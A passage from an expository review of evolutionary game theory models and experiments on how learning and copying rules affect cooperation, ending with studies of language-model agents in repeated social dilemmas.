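Copiers who choose among the same reactive strategies tend to cycle between cooperation and defection, or to defect most of the time. The main model in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* allows a fairly direct comparison. Everyone uses one strategy until a random newcomer does better against it and takes over. Players cooperate more than half the time only if the cost is below about 22.5% of the benefit. When the cost is 50% of the benefit, this population mostly defects, while gradient learners with varied rates cooperate almost fully.

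The gradient learners with varied rates can recover from widespread defection because they don't all use the same strategy, and no one gives up a strategy merely because someone else earns more. Small steps alone do not explain the difference. The same paper describes populations in which everyone uses the same strategy and moves gradually towards higher payoffs. Both p and q rise if the population's degree of reciprocity starts above c/b and fall if it starts below, and the degree of reciprocity never crosses c/b.

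Gradient learners adjust q in response to even the tiny effect of rare mistakes on their payoffs, so unlike copiers, they don't drift into excessive generosity.

Wolfe and Plotkin conclude that varied learning sustains cooperation and copying does not, but their comparison assumes that copiers rarely try new strategies. Tkadlec and colleagues found that copiers who explore more often can also cooperate most of the time. Both results suggest that cooperation lasts longer when a population keeps using a variety of strategies, whether slow learners preserve that variety or explorers renew it.

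### How much must the learners know?

Gradient learners need very good information about their partners, though they need no foresight or concern for others. To know whether cooperating more would raise their payoff, players have to know how strongly partners would respond, which in Wolfe and Plotkin's model requires an exact average over 2,500 people. Real players would have to estimate that average from a few partners, and Wolfe and Plotkin don't know whether the resulting errors would favour cooperation or defection.

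McAvoy and colleagues tried a less demanding rule, in which players made a small random change to their strategy, tested it against their current partner and kept the change if it earned more. Mixed populations still did far better than permanent pairs, though some runs fell short of full cooperation. But these players compared exact expected payoffs and could detect an improvement as small as a trillionth. A player who judged by the payoffs from an actual game would often mistake luck for improvement.

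Learning is also slow. The mixed populations took about 100,000 steps to approach full cooperation, and about a million when their starting strategies were spread evenly. At 10,000 rounds per game, 100,000 steps amount to a billion rounds for each player.

The simple rule about c/b also depends on the restriction to reactive strategies. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, calculated the gradient at 6,561 memory-one strategies, for populations in which everyone uses the same strategy and the cost is a tenth of the benefit. All four cooperation probabilities rose at 1,424 of these strategies and all four fell at 3,269. At nearly all the others, some rose while others fell, so players could become more cooperative after one outcome and less so after another. The players in the main simulations by McAvoy and colleagues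 used memory-one strategies and still learned to cooperate, but Wolfe and Plotkin have not tested whether varied learning rates would also help such players.

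## Which ways of learning survive when they compete?

In the models described so far, the modeller chose how players learn. But people may abandon a way of learning that earns them little, so some modellers let update rules compete. Selfish learning wins in some of these models but not in others, depending on how long each rule is used before it is judged and which other rules it competes against.

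### A game between learning rules

Most of these models add a third, slower time scale, on which learning rules spread or die out according to the payoffs they bring. Players keep the same rule while they play rounds and change their strategies. To predict which rules survive, a modeller can pair each rule with every other, record the average payoffs, and treat each rule as a strategy in a larger game.

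Consider two introspective players in a single-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If they never explore at random, each cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)), which is 27% at a selection strength β of 1 and 12% at β = 2. A player's average payoff is then:

| | Partner has β = 1 | Partner has β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player has β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Player has β = 2 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

This table is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The player who responds more strongly to payoffs always earns more, but both earn less if both do so. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let β evolve and found that it kept rising in most prisoner's dilemmas, while players defected more and more. The exceptions were games with little temptation to defect against a cooperator. In those games, a player who sometimes cooperates makes the partner more likely to cooperate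 too, which can outweigh the payoff lost by cooperating.

Noisy learning can also be an advantage in snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. A noisy learner who is stuck cooperating with a defector will eventually defect, although this lowers their payoff. The more sensitive partner then starts to cooperate, and the noisy learner ends up in the better role. In one such game, β stopped rising at about 5.6.

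Couto and colleagues also studied pairs choosing between always defect and tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Depending on how much players cared about the future, β could rise indefinitely or settle at a finite value, or the population could split into noisy and sensitive learners. When they tried four other learning rules in place of introspection, the outcome for the same game could be quite different.

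### Selfish learners against fair-minded ones

Players who can choose any memory-one strategy have more ways to influence each other. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues studied fixed pairs in games averaging 1,000 rounds (*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, 2021). Selfish learners kept small strategy changes that earned them more, as in the random search described in the last section. With b = 2 and c = 1, about 6% of selfish pairs with random starting strategies ended up cooperating, and nearly all the others ended up defecting. Pairs that started with always defect never moved away from mutual defection.

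The rival rule is called fairness-mediated team learning, or FMTL. At each step, an FMTL player does the following:

1. Work out the difference d between the two players' payoffs.
2. Choose a goal. With probability e^(−d²/(2σ²)), the goal is to raise the pair's total payoff. Otherwise, it is to make the two payoffs more equal.
3. Try a slightly different strategy and keep it if it serves that goal.

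The parameter σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. At σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, a player tries to raise the total payoff 100% of the time when the two players' payoffs are equal, 61% when they differ by 0.1, and 1% when they differ by 0.3.

Suppose an FMTL player and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL player tries to raise the total by cooperating a little. This puts the selfish learner ahead, and the FMTL player then looks for a strategy that narrows the gap. Eventually it finds one that rewards cooperation enough that the selfish learner gains by cooperating. When the two types of learner started from random strategies, more than 99% of pairs reached the best outcome.

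Both goals, a high total payoff and equality, are necessary. Selfish partners exploited players who cared only about the total, and players who cared only about equality often ended up with equal but low payoffs. Combining equality with selfishness worked about as badly as selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules spread through a large population according to their average payoffs. The winner depended on how many chances players had to revise their strategies before the rules competed:

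- With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won.
- With slightly more, either rule could win, depending on which was more common at the start.
- After about 60 steps, FMTL took over even from a small initial share.

FMTL needs this time because its users first lose payoff by cooperating with a defector. Even later, a selfish learner never earns less than their FMTL partner. Selfish learning dies out anyway because selfish learners do badly with each other. After long learning, two selfish learners each average close to 0, whereas an FMTL player paired with a selfish learner averages close to 1. This disadvantage should shrink as FMTL spreads, because the remaining selfish learners are nearly always paired with FMTL players, who lead them to cooperate.

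FMTL also won in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, where gradient learners did poorly even in mixed populations. But only 20% of pairs with one FMTL player reached the best outcome, compared with 3% of selfish pairs. FMTL had no clear advantage in some snowdrift games and in a version of the battle of the sexes. Selfish learners already earned nearly the highest possible average payoff in these games, though often split very unequally between the two players, and selection in the model depends only on average payoffs.

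### Does FMTL also work for players who copy?

McAvoy and colleagues tested whether the result depended on players searching alone. In a population of 100, each copier considered a role model and a third player. A selfish copier checked whether the role model earned more against the third player than the copier did. An FMTL copier checked whether the role model and the third player had a higher total payoff, or more equal payoffs, than the copier and the third player. Copies contained small errors.

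Average payoffs rose for both kinds of copier as more copiers used FMTL, and a selfish copier would always have gained by switching to FMTL. However, each simulation kept the number of FMTL users fixed, so the test shows an incentive to switch but doesn't simulate switching.

Copying also makes the two rules less distinct, because a selfish player can copy a strategy that spread thanks to its fairness. Caring only about the total payoff left players open to exploitation by selfish partners when players searched alone, but it was enough to improve everyone's payoffs among copiers. The benefits of FMTL therefore don't require individual learning, but there is less reason to include fairness when players copy.

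### When players copy the rule along with the strategy

A rule can also spread because its users rarely give it up. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) placed 10,000 players on a lattice with four neighbours each. Each player's strategy was either to cooperate or to defect, and players who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied that neighbour's update rule. Three rules competed, two at a time: copying the best neighbour, a Moran rule limited to neighbours, and the replicator rule. Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

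The replicator rule usually won. Moran players almost disappeared against it, even when they started as three quarters of the population. Players who copied the best lost ground to replicator players but usually survived in small numbers. Players who copied the best also mostly displaced Moran players.

Cooperation fell as the replicator rule took over. On this lattice, cooperators survive when everyone copies the best and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is below 1.5, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. They die out when everyone uses the replicator rule. Even when players could not change rules, a population in which 1% used the replicator rule cooperated much less than one in which everyone copied the best.

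Letting rules evolve had the opposite effect when copying the best competed with the Moran rule. In one example, 12% of players started out copying the best, the rest started with the Moran rule, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 1.2. Cooperation died out after about 300 generations when the rules were fixed, but when they could evolve, copying the best took over and about three quarters of the players ended up cooperating.

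Moyano and Sánchez suspected that the replicator rule won because its users seldom switched. Suppose that only one of a player's four neighbours earns more, by a quarter of the largest possible difference. A player who copies the best always switches. A replicator player picks that neighbour a quarter of the time and then copies them with probability one quarter, so they switch only about 6% of the time. Because a switch can also replace the player's rule, players keep the replicator rule longer even if it earns them no more.

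To test this, they had the Moran players revise only once every 100 generations. These slow players prospered, and replicator players tended to die out. But when slow and normal players all copied the best, the slow ones did not take over completely, so persistence can't be the whole explanation.

In this model, rules change as often as strategies, so a rule can disappear before it has had time to benefit the players who use it. FMTL would probably do badly under these conditions, since selfish learning beat it when players had few learning steps. The outcome also depends on the lattice. Moyano and Sánchez showed for two of their rules that in a well-mixed population, everyone ends up defecting and each rule keeps its initial share.

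### Learners against players who never learn

Learning itself may not be worth having, since two trial-and-error learners often end up defecting. Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation Facilitated by Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Aspiration Levels*, let aspiration learners compete with players whose target payoff never changed. Both kinds tended to repeat actions that met their target, but learners also moved it towards recent payoffs after every round:

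new target = (1 − h) × old target + h × payoff just received.

Non-learners have a learning rate h of 0. The payoffs were 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 for being exploited. A non-learner with a target between 2 and 4 therefore plays win-stay, lose-shift, while one with a target below 0 is satisfied with every payoff and keeps defecting.

The simulations started with 500 non-learners of the second kind. Each pair played 200 rounds, and players then copied each other's starting target and learning rate, with small random changes. They did not copy what others had learned during play.

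Cooperation evolved in three stages. First, learning spread, because two learners can escape from mutual defection after a mistake. Suppose that both have a target of about 2, that h is 0.1, and that player 2 cooperates by accident:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Targets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates by mistake | 5 and 0 | 2.30 and 1.80 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 2.27 and 1.82 |
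| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 | 2.04 and 2.14 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 2.04 and 2.12 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 and 4 | 2.23 and 2.31 |

By the end of round 3, each player has exploited the other once, and both targets are above 2. Mutual defection no longer satisfies either player, so both switch to cooperation, which does.

In the second stage, starting targets slowly rose because learners with higher targets began to cooperate sooner. Players who started with a target above 2 cooperated from the second round on, and once some appeared, they quickly took over. Learning rates then fell somewhat in the third stage. In one run, learning had spread after about 39,000 generations, but starting targets took about 350,000 generations to pass 2.

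Once cooperation was established, players no longer needed to learn, and their learning rates drifted up and down. When Tanabe and Masuda added a penalty for learning, the rates declined instead. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps individuals find a useful behaviour and evolution later makes it innate.

Several conditions have to hold:

- **Some mistakes, but not too many.** Without mistakes, two learners who are satisfied with mutual defection never leave it. When players made mistakes in 10% of moves, cooperation was no longer stable.
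- **Long enough games.** Learners need time to reach cooperation and benefit from it.
- **Slow learning.** With these payoffs, h must be below about 0.18. A faster learner lowers their target too much after being exploited and is satisfied with mutual defection again. In a donation game, the same formula gives a limit of 1 − √(c/b), or 0.42 with b = 3 and c = 1.
- **Suitable payoffs.** Three times the payoff for mutual defection must exceed the payoff for mutual cooperation plus twice the payoff for being exploited. In a donation game, this means that b is less than 3c. Under the same condition, non-learners who are satisfied with mutual defection can resist win-stay, lose-shift, so it may mark the games in which learning is needed.

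There is little evidence for other settings, with only five runs for each combination. The range of non-learners was also limited, and none could play tit-for-tat, which can spread among defectors without learning once a few players use it. The simulations therefore show that learning can lead to cooperation, but not that it would be necessary in populations with a wider choice of strategies.

### Learning within a limited set of options

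In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, all players adjust to their partner by introspection, but they differ in which options they consider (cooperate, defect or opt out). If either player opts out, both receive 0.25. After players have adjusted, sets of options spread through social learning or other selection by payoff.

When payoffs hardly influenced introspection, players who could defect or opt out took over from those with other pairs of options. Players who could cooperate or opt out took over when payoffs influenced introspection strongly, because they stayed with cooperative partners and quickly left defectors. Responding strongly to payoffs led introspective players to defect in the single-round donation game, but here it helped cooperation because some players could not defect and could safely opt out instead of being exploited.

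Whether a new type spreads may depend on how often it meets its own kind. With b = 3, c = 1 and strong introspection, two players who can cooperate or opt out earn 2 each. Such a player earns only 0.125 against someone who can defect or opt out, which is less than the 0.243 that players who can defect or opt out earn with each other. If these are the only two types in a well-mixed population, the cooperative one needs a share of about 7% before it can spread. A lone learner among Tanabe and Masuda's defectors has a similar problem, because it needs a second learner to reach cooperation. FMTL players can start from a much smaller share because they also do well with selfish partners.

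The results for these pairs of options were similar on a lattice, where players copied their neighbours' sets. When players could have any set of one to three options, unconditional cooperators sometimes took over at intermediate strengths of introspection. They survived among players who could cooperate or opt out, and earned more than those players once the defectors had gone.

### How the list of competitors affects the winner

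FMTL succeeds against selfish learning, but it is not necessarily the best possible rule. McAvoy and colleagues describe a coercive learner who tries to earn twice as much as the partner. With b = 2 and c = 1, this player averaged 1.18 against a selfish learner, who averaged 0.59. An FMTL player earns about 1 against a selfish learner. The coercive rule might do badly against itself or against FMTL, but the researchers did not include it in the evolutionary contest.

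*Evolving Rules* (2025) examines Cournot firms that either copy successful rivals or choose the best reply to them. It notes that earlier results on how learning rules evolve do not apply when firms can choose only between these two. It also describes a coordination-game study in which players could switch between copying and best replies. The players always reached the most efficient equilibrium, but either rule could become the one everyone used. We may therefore learn little about how well a population does from knowing which rule survives.

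How players meet could matter as much as which learning rules compete. Selfish learners did badly against FMTL because fixed pairs of selfish learners so often defect. But Wolfe and Plotkin found that in large populations, selfish learners with varied learning rates can come to cooperate without any concern for fairness. FMTL would have a much smaller advantage there, and selfish learning might survive.

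## How do people learn in repeated social dilemmas?

Many of the models so far assume that people copy whoever earns more. In experiments, people respond mainly to how others behave and to what they themselves did last. They pay some attention to others' earnings if they can see them, but less than these models assume.

### How many choices look like copying?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tested the assumption with 400 students in groups of 16. Each group was arranged on a 4 × 4 lattice whose edges wrapped around, so every student had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose whether to cooperate with all four neighbours or with none. Cooperating cost €0.10 per neighbour and gave each neighbour €0.30. Students could compare their earnings with their neighbours'. They kept the same neighbours throughout in 15 groups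 and were given new places each round in the other ten.

At the start, 62% of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours matched the move of whoever had earned the most in the player's neighbourhood. Zheng and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that people imitate. But there are only two possible moves, so random choices would also match half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore modelled each student's choice as either random or a copy of the top earner's move. In this model, a 62% match requires about 76% of choices to be random and 24% to be copies, because half of the random choices match by chance.

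The share of choices that didn't match the rule fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% at the end. Defection became more common as the game went on, which could explain the drop even if students didn't learn to copy. A defector usually earns more than the cooperators nearby, so someone who simply keeps defecting also matches the rule most of the time.

Students also switched moves about a quarter of the time when all four neighbours had made the same move as them, leaving no other move to copy. That is far more exploration than most models allow, and than the 5% that ruined cooperation in Nowak and May's model.

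Cooperation started at about 70% and declined similarly whether or not neighbours stayed the same. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who copy the best neighbour but often choose at random, fixed neighbours also made almost no difference. So even if people copy their neighbours, they may do it too unreliably to keep clusters of cooperators together.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes a similar experiment on a 13 × 13 lattice. More than 70% of moves matched the rule of copying the best. But simulated players who always followed this rule ended up with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, while people reached a level in between.

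These tests also check only for copied moves, whereas players in models of repeated games copy whole strategies. A student who copies a neighbour's tit-for-tat may well make a different move from the neighbour's last one.

### A thousand students on two networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where students had between two and 16 neighbours. Many simulations in which players copy one another had suggested that unequal networks like this would be especially good for cooperation.

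Players earned 7 points each for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing when they faced a defector. The students again played the same move against all their neighbours. Over 51 rounds, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60% to 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical.

After each round, students saw what every neighbour had done and how much that neighbour had earned per partner. Their next move depended on how many neighbours had cooperated, not on the largest payoff difference they saw.

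The same students then played 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time, and cooperation was low from the start. However, they had just seen cooperation decline over 51 rounds, which may have made them less willing to cooperate. Traulsen and colleagues used separate groups for fixed and changing neighbours, so their comparison avoids this problem.

### Moody conditional cooperation

A conditional cooperator is more likely to cooperate when others do. The students on both networks behaved like this mainly when they had just cooperated. After defecting, they were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours did, and if anything were slightly less likely to when many neighbours cooperated. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's last move.

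Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe it with three numbers. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, a player cooperates

- with probability a + kx after cooperating
- with probability d after defecting.

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports an experiment that indicates how much a player's mood, meaning their own last move, affects cooperation. Each player had four neighbours. Having cooperated in the last round raised a player's chance of cooperating by about 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than three. The player's own last move therefore had about three times the effect of all four neighbours' moves together.

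But this doesn't prove that individual people have moods, because pooling data from people who cooperate at different but steady rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of a population cooperates in 80% of rounds and the other half in 20%, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the more cooperative half, so 68% of those who cooperated will cooperate again, compared with 32% of those who defected.

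Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked their result by assigning each student's sequence of moves to a random place in the network. The response to neighbours disappeared, which is good evidence that it was real. Students' moves after cooperating still differed from their moves after defecting, because each student's own sequence was unchanged, so the check can't distinguish moody people from a mixture of steady ones. Cimini and Sánchez acknowledge that the pattern describes people in aggregate, and that the data on single players are too noisy to measure each person's three numbers.

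The aggregate pattern itself seems solid. Cimini and Sánchez count at least five experiments that show it, including one at a fair in Barcelona with participants aged 17 to 87.

### Which update rule fits?

If people behave this way, the shape of the network should hardly affect how often they cooperate. In simulations reported in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperated equally often on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then confirmed this prediction for two networks.

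Cimini and Sánchez asked how people might come to behave like this. They simulated 1,000 players, each with their own values of a, k and d. After each round, players revised these values with one of seven update rules. A successful rule had to produce about the right amount of cooperation, give the same result on every network, and lead to stable values similar to those measured in people.

| Update rule | Cooperation in the long run | Values of a, k and d |
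|---|---|---|
| Copying that favours higher earners (four rules) | Depends on the network, often zero | Usually one set survives, and it differs from run to run |
| Copying a random neighbour | Stays near the starting level | One random set survives |
| Small steps towards the best reply to neighbours' last moves | Zero | Players always defect |
| Reinforcement learning | About 30% on every network | Similar in every run and compatible with those of people |

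Like the aspiration learners described earlier, the reinforcement learners adjusted a, k and d according to whether they had earned more than a target payoff. They never used information about what anyone else earned, so the network made no difference.

The target had to lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With a higher target, players tended to alternate and cooperated about half the time. With a target below the payoff for mutual defection, the network mattered again. When targets followed recent payoffs, they stayed in the middle range on average, and cooperation was around 20%.

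Only reinforcement learning passed the test, but the simulations put the copying rules at a disadvantage. Copiers never explored, unlike the students in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, and exploration can completely change the results of copying. The simulations also assumed part of the result, because no player could respond to neighbours after defecting.

Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that simulated players can show the moody pattern if they sometimes copy a random neighbour's move and otherwise copy the best. In their simulations, though, such copiers reproduced only one of five regularities in human play. The five are moodiness, no effect of the network, a decline in cooperation over time, lower earnings for cooperators, and distinct types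 of player. Simulated players whose choices depend on shared feelings about social roles reproduced four of the five at least most of the time. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) accounts for the Aragón students' behaviour with a model in which players weigh self-interest against conforming to a norm.

### Does it matter whether people can see others' earnings?

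If people copy successful neighbours, hiding neighbours' earnings should change what they do. Grujić and Lenaerts tested this with 144 participants on 4 × 4 lattices over 50 rounds. Of these, 80 saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and 64 saw only the moves. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost.

Cooperation began at about 50% and fell to around 30% within ten rounds, whether or not earnings were visible. The distributions of cooperation and earnings across participants did not differ significantly between the two versions. A regression on single decisions found less cooperation when earnings were visible, about 33% compared with 40% in the middle of the game. But the regression treated every decision as independent, even though 144 people in nine groups made repeated decisions, so it overstates how certain the difference is.

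Seeing earnings had its clearest effect on when people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts estimate that, with a payoff difference of ten points, players had a 44% chance of switching if they could see earnings and a 35% chance if they couldn't. With no difference, the chance was about 29% in both versions.

So payoff differences predicted switching even among people who couldn't see them. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns little and has good reason to defect, even without knowing what the neighbours earn. An experimenter who saw only that low earners switch more often might mistake this for copying. Comparing the versions with and without visible earnings avoids this mistake, because only the additional effect in the visible version can come from seeing the earnings. Even that effect may not be deliberate copying, since Grujić and Lenaerts point out that people may simply react emotionally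 to earning less than their neighbours.

In an earlier experiment, Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between showing people each neighbour's payoff and showing them only the averages for cooperators and defectors. But both groups could compare the two moves, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when people can't. In a Cournot market experiment, Apesteguia and colleagues found that people did copy when they saw how well their competitors were doing, and copied more when the payoff gap was larger. This kind of copying produces the spite effect.

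### How many rounds do people need to remember?

It is hard to change how much people remember, but an experimenter can control how much of the past they are shown. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, did this with 368 students in groups of eight. In each of 150 rounds, students played another member of their group, meeting each one about once every seven rounds. The screen showed what both players had done in their last L meetings, where L ranged from 0 to 4, depending on the group. Because partners were anonymous, students couldn't use any other memories of them. The benefit of cooperation was twice the cost.

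About half of the students cooperated at first, and cooperation then fell in every version. When students saw no history, it kept falling to about 10%. When the screen showed one to four past meetings, cooperation recovered and eventually passed 50%, so showing one meeting was enough for most of the gain.

Cooperation was highest with a memory of two rounds, at about 60% in the second half of the game. Ma and colleagues report that this rate was significantly higher only than the rates with no memory and with four rounds. They conclude that a limited memory is best, but the experiment doesn't establish that two rounds are better than one or three.

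Ma and colleagues explain a peak in cooperation by two opposing effects of memory. Students who saw a longer record of mutual cooperation were less likely to defect. In the fitted model, the chance of defecting after seeing only mutual cooperation is 30% with one round, 9% with two and 3% with three. But a longer record also keeps old defections visible. Students who saw two or more rounds of mutual defection were less likely to start cooperating again than those who saw only one. The model matches the average cooperation rates well, but it has two adjustable parameters and only four averages to match.

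### What if people forget?

The screen in that experiment kept a full record of earlier rounds, so participants didn't have to remember them. *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) measured how well people remember without such help. In the experiment, 216 participants saw the names and photographs of simulated partners, who cooperated or defected at random. At each later meeting, participants had to recall what the partner did last time, and they earned €0.05 for each correct answer.

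People misremembered what a partner had done 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with 15. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so a 24% error rate is about what we would expect if people guessed half the time. Meeting even one other partner between two meetings with the same partner roughly doubled the errors. The number of earlier meetings with the same partner made no difference, and people remembered defections no better than cooperation.

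Stevens and colleagues then gave these forgetting rates to simulated players. Each simulation began with 11 players using each of nine strategies, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. More successful strategies spread until only one was left. With the forgetting rates for 10 and 15 partners, always defect won 83% of the simulations, grim trigger won the rest, and players cooperated in 6% of interactions. With the rates for five partners, they still cooperated in only 13%.

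Reciprocity can still encourage cooperation when players forget. A tit-for-tat player who misremembers 24% of the time cooperates with probability 0.76 after the partner cooperates and 0.24 after the partner defects, which gives a degree of reciprocity of 0.52. In a long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the partner gains by cooperating if this degree is above one third, so cooperation is still worthwhile. The bigger problem is that two such players cooperate only half the time. If they also forgive a third of the defections they remember, they cooperate in about 76% of rounds, and their degree of reciprocity stays just above one third. Generous tit-for-tat forgave equally often in the simulations and lost, but games there lasted only ten rounds and exploiting a cooperator was more tempting.

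The memory task was also unusually hard in one respect, because the partners acted at random. Real people are more consistent, so others can remember that somebody is generally reliable instead of recalling their last move, and Stevens and colleagues suggest that people do something like this. They also describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind in which a distracting memory task between rounds seemed to make people switch from a more complex strategy to a simpler one resembling tit-for-tat.

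### Learning how to begin

In many laboratory experiments, people play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, collected data on 2,612 participants in 161 sessions of this kind. These are the average cooperation rates after each possible outcome of a round:

| Last round | Player cooperates next |
|---|---|
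| Both cooperated | 97% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 33% |
| Only the player cooperated | 31% |
| Both defected | 5% |

On average, people behaved like a forgiving version of grim trigger. The last row is very different from win-stay, lose-shift, which does very well in many simulations. The second row also differs from moody conditional cooperation, because people who had just defected were much more likely to cooperate if their partner had cooperated.

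These four rates hardly changed with experience or with the payoffs. What changed was how people opened a game, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built their model on this. In the model, a player opens with cooperation with probability

1/(1 + e^(0.268 − 1.291Δ − E)).

Here Δ is the continuation probability minus the value at which grim trigger and always defect would earn the same against opponents split evenly between the two strategies. In a donation game, that value is 2c/(b + c). E is the player's experience and starts at zero. After each game, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff to E if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if they opened with defection. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

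With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, Δ is 0.4, and a new player opens with cooperation 56% of the time. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation raise this rate to 89%. If the player instead exploits the partner once and both then defect, the rate falls to 49%. If the player cooperates first, is exploited and then defects for the rest of the game, it falls to 54%. Successful cooperation therefore changes the rate much more than a single betrayal does, because its rewards add up over the whole game.

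Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model by predicting cooperation in sessions they hadn't used to fit it. The typical error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 23 for always guessing the overall average. Machine learning methods with many more inputs did about equally well on familiar kinds of game, but most did significantly worse on unfamiliar ones. Letting the model's players also learn how to act in later rounds did not improve the predictions.

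People in the model don't copy each other, and they learn from a handful of games, whereas Q-learners need many thousands of rounds. Participants met one partner at a time, so they had little opportunity to find out who was doing well and copy them. The model's success therefore doesn't show that people prefer to learn alone.

Chance also matters, because people who start out the same can end up behaving very differently depending on whom they meet first. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 identical learners in a game with moderate incentives to cooperate. Even after 10,000 games, cooperation ranged from 0% to 79% across the middle 90% of groups.

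### What can play among strangers show?

This variation is a reason for caution about the large network experiment. It had over a thousand participants, but only one lattice and one unequal network. That is a small sample, although larger groups vary less and the two curves were very similar.

Students in the network experiments also made one move for all their neighbours, so they could not punish a defector without punishing every cooperator next to them. In many models, being able to treat each neighbour differently helps sustain cooperation, and in Kirchkamp's simulations cooperation depended on it. Ma and colleagues let students respond to each partner separately, and more than half of the moves were cooperative even though the benefit was only twice the cost. Grujić and Lenaerts offered a benefit of five times the cost, but with one move for everyone, and cooperation stayed below 40%.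 The two experiments differ in other ways, so they are only suggestive evidence that responding to each partner separately helps cooperation. But the network experiments don't show that lasting ties are unimportant when people can reciprocate with each neighbour.

People outside the laboratory can often choose whom to deal with. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues expect that having this choice would change their results considerably, and they cite experiments with groups of up to 20 people that suggest the same.

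Finally, people bring habits to these experiments. In most of them, between 50% and 70% of participants cooperated in the first round, before the game could have taught them anything. An hour of anonymous play for modest sums can show how people adjust these habits, but not where they came from. People may have acquired them by copying family and friends over many years, even if they rarely copy strangers in an experiment.

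## How do memory and copying affect cooperation among language-model agents?

In some recent studies, the players in these games are agents run by large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Before each move, the researchers' software sends the model a prompt that contains the rules, the agent's goal and the results of earlier rounds. The model replies with text, often including some reasoning, and ends with a move.

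In most of the earlier models, a player's strategy was a short list of probabilities, such as (0.9, 0.3). How a language-model agent plays depends instead on how a company trained the model and on the exact wording of the prompt. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the agent remembers only the rounds that the prompt shows. The model also doesn't change during a game, so the agent doesn't learn as a Q-learner does, though it can respond to what the prompt shows about its partner.

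Training can leave a language model with habits that have little to do with the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses the units they have left with probability p. When p is 0, contributing has no benefit, but four of the five models still contributed between 18 and 37 units on average. A neutral rewording of the prompt had little effect. When the prompt also stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, the average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One sentence in a prompt can thus affect cooperation as much as the update rule does in models with simpler agents.

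### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds agents could see. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, and two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the agents that another round would follow with a probability of 99% and that they should maximise their long-run payoff. It showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times, in four games:

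- a prisoner's dilemma, equivalent to a donation game with b = 2c plus a fixed payment each round
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a trust game, where one of the two players has much more to gain from defecting than the other
- the traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it takes 2 more from the other. Naming 5 counts as cooperation.

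Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These examples show how much the effect varied:

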